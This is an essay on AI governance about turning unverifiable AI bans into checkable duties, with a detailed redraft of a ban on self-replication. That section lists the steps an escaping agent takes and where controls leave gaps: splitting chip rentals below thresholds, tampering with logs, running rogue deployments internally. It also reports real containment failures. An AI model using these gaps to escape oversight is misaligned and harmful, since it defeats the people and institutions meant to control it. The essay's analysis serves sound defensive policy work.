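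If a harm is severe enough, an unverified ban on it can be worth more than an inspected ban on a lesser harm. Suppose that one harm would cause 1,000 units of damage and has a 10% chance of happening this decade, and that an unverified ban would lower the chance to 9%. The ban would prevent 10 units of damage on average. Suppose that another harm would cause only 10 units of damage but has a 50% chance of happening, and that an inspected ban would lower the chance to 5%. That ban would prevent 4.5 units on average, less than half as much.

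But that result depends on a one-point reduction that nobody could measure. If cautious states obeyed and a reckless one took the lead, the ban might instead raise the chance of disaster to 11%. There is also little precedent, since *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep severe harms on the agenda, but it does not show that an unverified ban would reduce them.

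Supporters of unverified norms reply that a norm can prepare the way for a verified treaty, as the 1925 ban on using gas did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A norm gives negotiators agreed wording to build on. It also gives employees a rule to cite when they object to a project, and governments can write it into national law before they agree on inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban superintelligence and cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists.

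However, armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and the ban on poison gas had no inspectors for 72 years. A norm can also restrain some governments more than others, because breaches are more likely to be exposed in countries with a free press. Signatories could reduce the risk of a long wait for inspections by setting a date to review whether monitoring has become possible.

Research can also make a ban easier to verify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the American and Soviet measurements at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988 as research that made later agreements possible. Some people in the AI industry want similar preparation now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through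 international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the US government use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Researchers are looking for ways to verify compliance even with limits on AI research, which leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores some methods. It acknowledges that such work could guide evaders but concludes that the benefits are much greater.

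For these reasons, the limits of today's tools should not set the agenda for the next decade. But *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that some problems may never have a technical solution, and Daley adds that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". States would be unwise to accept an obligation that depends on a device nobody has built, but they could agree on a test for the device. For example, a protocol might take effect only after a joint team of American and Chinese engineers had tried for six months to defeat the device and failed.

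Even a limit that inspectors can check may miss the harm. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models within the same compute limit. Safety tests can also miss it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot support the claims governments want them to support, and documents this "fragile assurance" in seven cases from several parts of the world. If a law required a model to refuse 99% of the dangerous requests on a published list, a developer could pass by training the model on the list. The model might still answer the same requests when they were reworded.

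States can reduce this problem without abandoning proxies by keeping part of a test secret and giving each limit an expiry date. They can also keep a broad prohibition in force alongside the limits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If serious incidents keep happening while every developer complies, states will know they chose the wrong proxy.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

Inspectors need a claim that evidence could prove wrong, so they cannot verify a goal such as "keep AI under human control". In their November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways the United States and China could check testable claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

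Suppose the goal is that no AI model should leave a data centre without permission. A checkable version might specify a place, a period and an amount, such as that no more than 200 gigabytes left a particular cluster in March, apart from transfers on an approved list.

Oversight relies on people with access, such as auditors who could read the cluster's network logs, question its engineers and compare the approved list with the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover not just a single AI system but the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

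With cryptography, the company could prove that the transfers in its log added up to less than 200 gigabytes without showing anyone what the files contained. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong writes that such proofs are already possible without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Infrastructure-based checks rely on equipment in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes devices on the data centre's cables that could record everything sent out. This would give inspectors a record that did not depend on the company's own log.

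Each approach can make up for weaknesses in the others. A cryptographic proof about a log doesn't cover transfers missing from the log, but a device on the cable could record them. The device would miss traffic on a second, hidden cable, but an auditor walking through the building might find that cable. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

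A narrow claim is also easier for a company to accept. Amodo recommends agreeing on a small set of claims that outsiders can check while developers keep their weights and data private. But a narrow claim leaves gaps. In this example, a model smaller than 200 gigabytes could leave the building without making the claim false. Engineers can explain the drawbacks of a lower figure, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Dong likewise treats where to draw red lines as a political decision.

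### Ways to redraft a ban

If negotiators cannot verify a ban, they can replace it with limits or duties that they can verify. The simplest replacement is a proxy limit. Scher and colleagues, for example, turned a ban on superintelligence into limits on training compute and a system for tracking chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a more cautious use of compute thresholds, in which crossing one would trigger audits of the developer's models, security and governance. A badly placed threshold would then do less damage than under a flat ban, because harmless projects that crossed it would face unnecessary audits but could continue.

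States can also control a precursor, something the prohibited act requires. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and orders, which would hinder someone trying to build a pathogen whether the design came from an AI system or a textbook. For AI development, the obvious precursor is the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would build on existing export controls.

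The experts in London suggested a precursor control on AI systems. Developers would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, and to large financial and cloud computing services. But they warned that a capable model might find a backdoor, or persuade someone to get what it needed.

Process duties regulate how a developer works rather than what it may build. They include publishing risk assessments, admitting auditors and protecting models from theft. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

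California has tried a version of this with its frontier AI law, SB 53. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies can verify their claims. The law responds to what *Trust but Verify* calls an "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure gives governments more evidence in the meantime.

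Process duties may also be easier for rivals to accept than a limit on capabilities. Daley describes advance warning of large training runs as "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", because both countries could continue development, though each would be less likely to be surprised.

A company can fulfil its process duties and still build a dangerous system. The checks may also be weak. The United Nations science brief warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a baseline, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only the top level aims to catch active deception, which rival governments would worry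 about most. A process duty also needs legal force, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks.

States can agree in advance to investigate the consequences of a breach that nobody can watch for. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing group of officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both countries, whose work would include consultation and review after an incident. Wagman wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so the parties would know beforehand which events should make them slow down.

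Smaller failures may give warning of a catastrophe that investigators could not undo. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Even organisations that test AI systems, such as the AI Security Institute, can lose control of them. A treaty could require its members to investigate such failures together and use the findings to tighten its rules.

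### Rewriting the ban on self-replication

An inspector enforcing the campaign's ban on self-replication would have to assess an ability that many ordinary coding agents partly share. But to escape, an agent usually has to obtain a model's weights, find computers to run them on, avoid detection, and keep running after it is detected. Negotiators could attach a duty to each of these steps.

Developers would first have to secure the weights of their most capable models. One way is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. On a connection of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to send. The same connection could still carry about 27 million four-kilobyte text replies a day. Inspectors could test the limit by trying to send out a dummy file.

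This duty would not cover open-weight models or a model small enough to be copied out quickly. It would also miss an agent that starts extra copies of itself on the company's own computers without moving the weights elsewhere, as in the "rogue deployments" that METR studied.

Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which considers methods that could be ready in about a year, distinguishes between checking where chips are, who uses them, and what they are used for. Identifying customers would show only who uses the chips, so an approved customer could still run an escaped agent, knowingly or not.

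The word "large" creates another gap. Suppose companies had to identify anyone who rented at least 64 chips. An agent that rented eight chips from each of ten companies would control 80 without reaching the threshold at any of them. Since a trained model can run on a few chips, this duty might expose an agent running many copies of itself but would probably miss a single copy. A lower threshold would catch more copies but would require identity checks on many students and small businesses.

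Operators would have to log what each agent did, on whose behalf, and which other agents it started. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties every action by an AI system to a responsible person or organisation, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into distinct agents that persist over time. Thick identification is difficult because agents can copy, split and merge. The logging duty mostly requires thin identification. If one agent started 40 others, the log would have to connect all 41 to the same customer, but nobody would need to decide whether they were one agent or 41.

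Logs would help investigators reconstruct an escape up to the moment the agent left. After that, the agent would no longer be acting on anyone's behalf, and its former operator's log would not show what it did. The agent might also alter the log before leaving, so the log would have to be tamper-evident, as Dong suggests.

Finally, developers would have to report escapes. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for American law, Khan (2026) points out that "critical safety incident" is hard to define, and that the definition determines whether governments can enforce a duty to report one. A treaty on self-replication could use a narrower definition, such as any case where an agent ran a copy of an AI model on a computer without the operator's permission.

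Europe's experience suggests that companies may not report incidents when their duty to do so is unclear. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

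Reporting deadlines also vary. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York will give them 72 hours when its rule takes effect in January 2027. But a developer cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended.

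If each of the four duties independently stopped or exposed half of all escapes, only about 6% would get past all four (0.5^4). In practice, the duties miss some of the same escapes. Someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer could avoid all four. A secret government laboratory might also be exempt, since the experts in London expected governments and companies to cite national security to avoid such restrictions.

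The duties also do not cover the other half of the campaign's entry, on systems that significantly improve themselves. Under them, a company could still let an AI system redesign itself in a secure building with complete logs and no escapes. Negotiators would therefore need a separate rule for self-improvement. They should also keep the original ban on unauthorised copying as the treaty's general prohibition, so that a developer that fulfilled the four duties would still be barred from releasing an agent designed to spread.

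### A sorting rule

States could decide what form each prohibition should take by asking these questions in order:

1. Would a breach in one country leave other countries' security largely unaffected? If so, use harmonised domestic law.
2. If not, could outsiders detect a breach in time to respond, with access that every party would accept? If so, negotiate an inspected treaty.
3. If not, does the harm depend on steps that outsiders could check? If so, redraft the ban as duties on those steps, with the original prohibition behind them.
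4. If it does not, declare a norm, fund research into monitoring and set a date to ask these questions again.

If a harm is so severe that nobody could reverse it, detection "in time" has to mean before the harm happens, and governments should be willing to grant inspectors more access than they would for lesser harms.

With harmonised domestic law, each country passes similar rules and enforces them itself. Belfield suggests that an international agency could harmonise and monitor these rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends a looser arrangement that it calls "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would share selected information about new threats and about ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Governments with fewer experts might also want help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international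 chemical and nuclear agencies encourage states to take part by supporting peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications.

The rule works badly for mass surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens does not usually threaten its neighbours' security, so the rule leaves the matter to domestic law. But the government that breaks a domestic ban may also write the law and control the courts. Harmonising rules across countries will not restrain a government that ignores its own laws, though other countries can criticise it, shelter its critics or refuse to sell it equipment.

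The rule also works poorly for mass persuasion. A foreign campaign to manipulate voters could threaten a country's security but might involve no step that inspectors could check, so under the rule, states would adopt a norm. The experts in London doubted that states could agree on what counts as "material" manipulation or prove that an AI system caused it. Without an agreed definition, governments could endlessly accuse each other of breaking the norm.

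Self-improving AI is the most worrying case. A secret breach could give a country a large advantage, and most of the evidence is in company records that a rival would not be allowed to read. States might impose some procedural duties, such as reporting how much research AI systems do, but otherwise a ban would be only a norm, which is least likely to hold when countries are most tempted to cheat. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests reconsidering an idea from the early nuclear era, an international monopoly on the technology. This would need less invasive monitoring than restrictions on every country's work, but it could erode national sovereignty. The United States, which rejects much weaker forms of global AI governance, would be very unlikely to agree.

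Governments could also abuse the rule. Verification depends partly on how much access states allow, so a government that disliked a ban could refuse inspectors, call the ban unverifiable and offer a norm instead. Other states could respond by proposing specific inspections they would accept on their own territory. A government that still refused would have to explain which of its secrets those inspections would expose.
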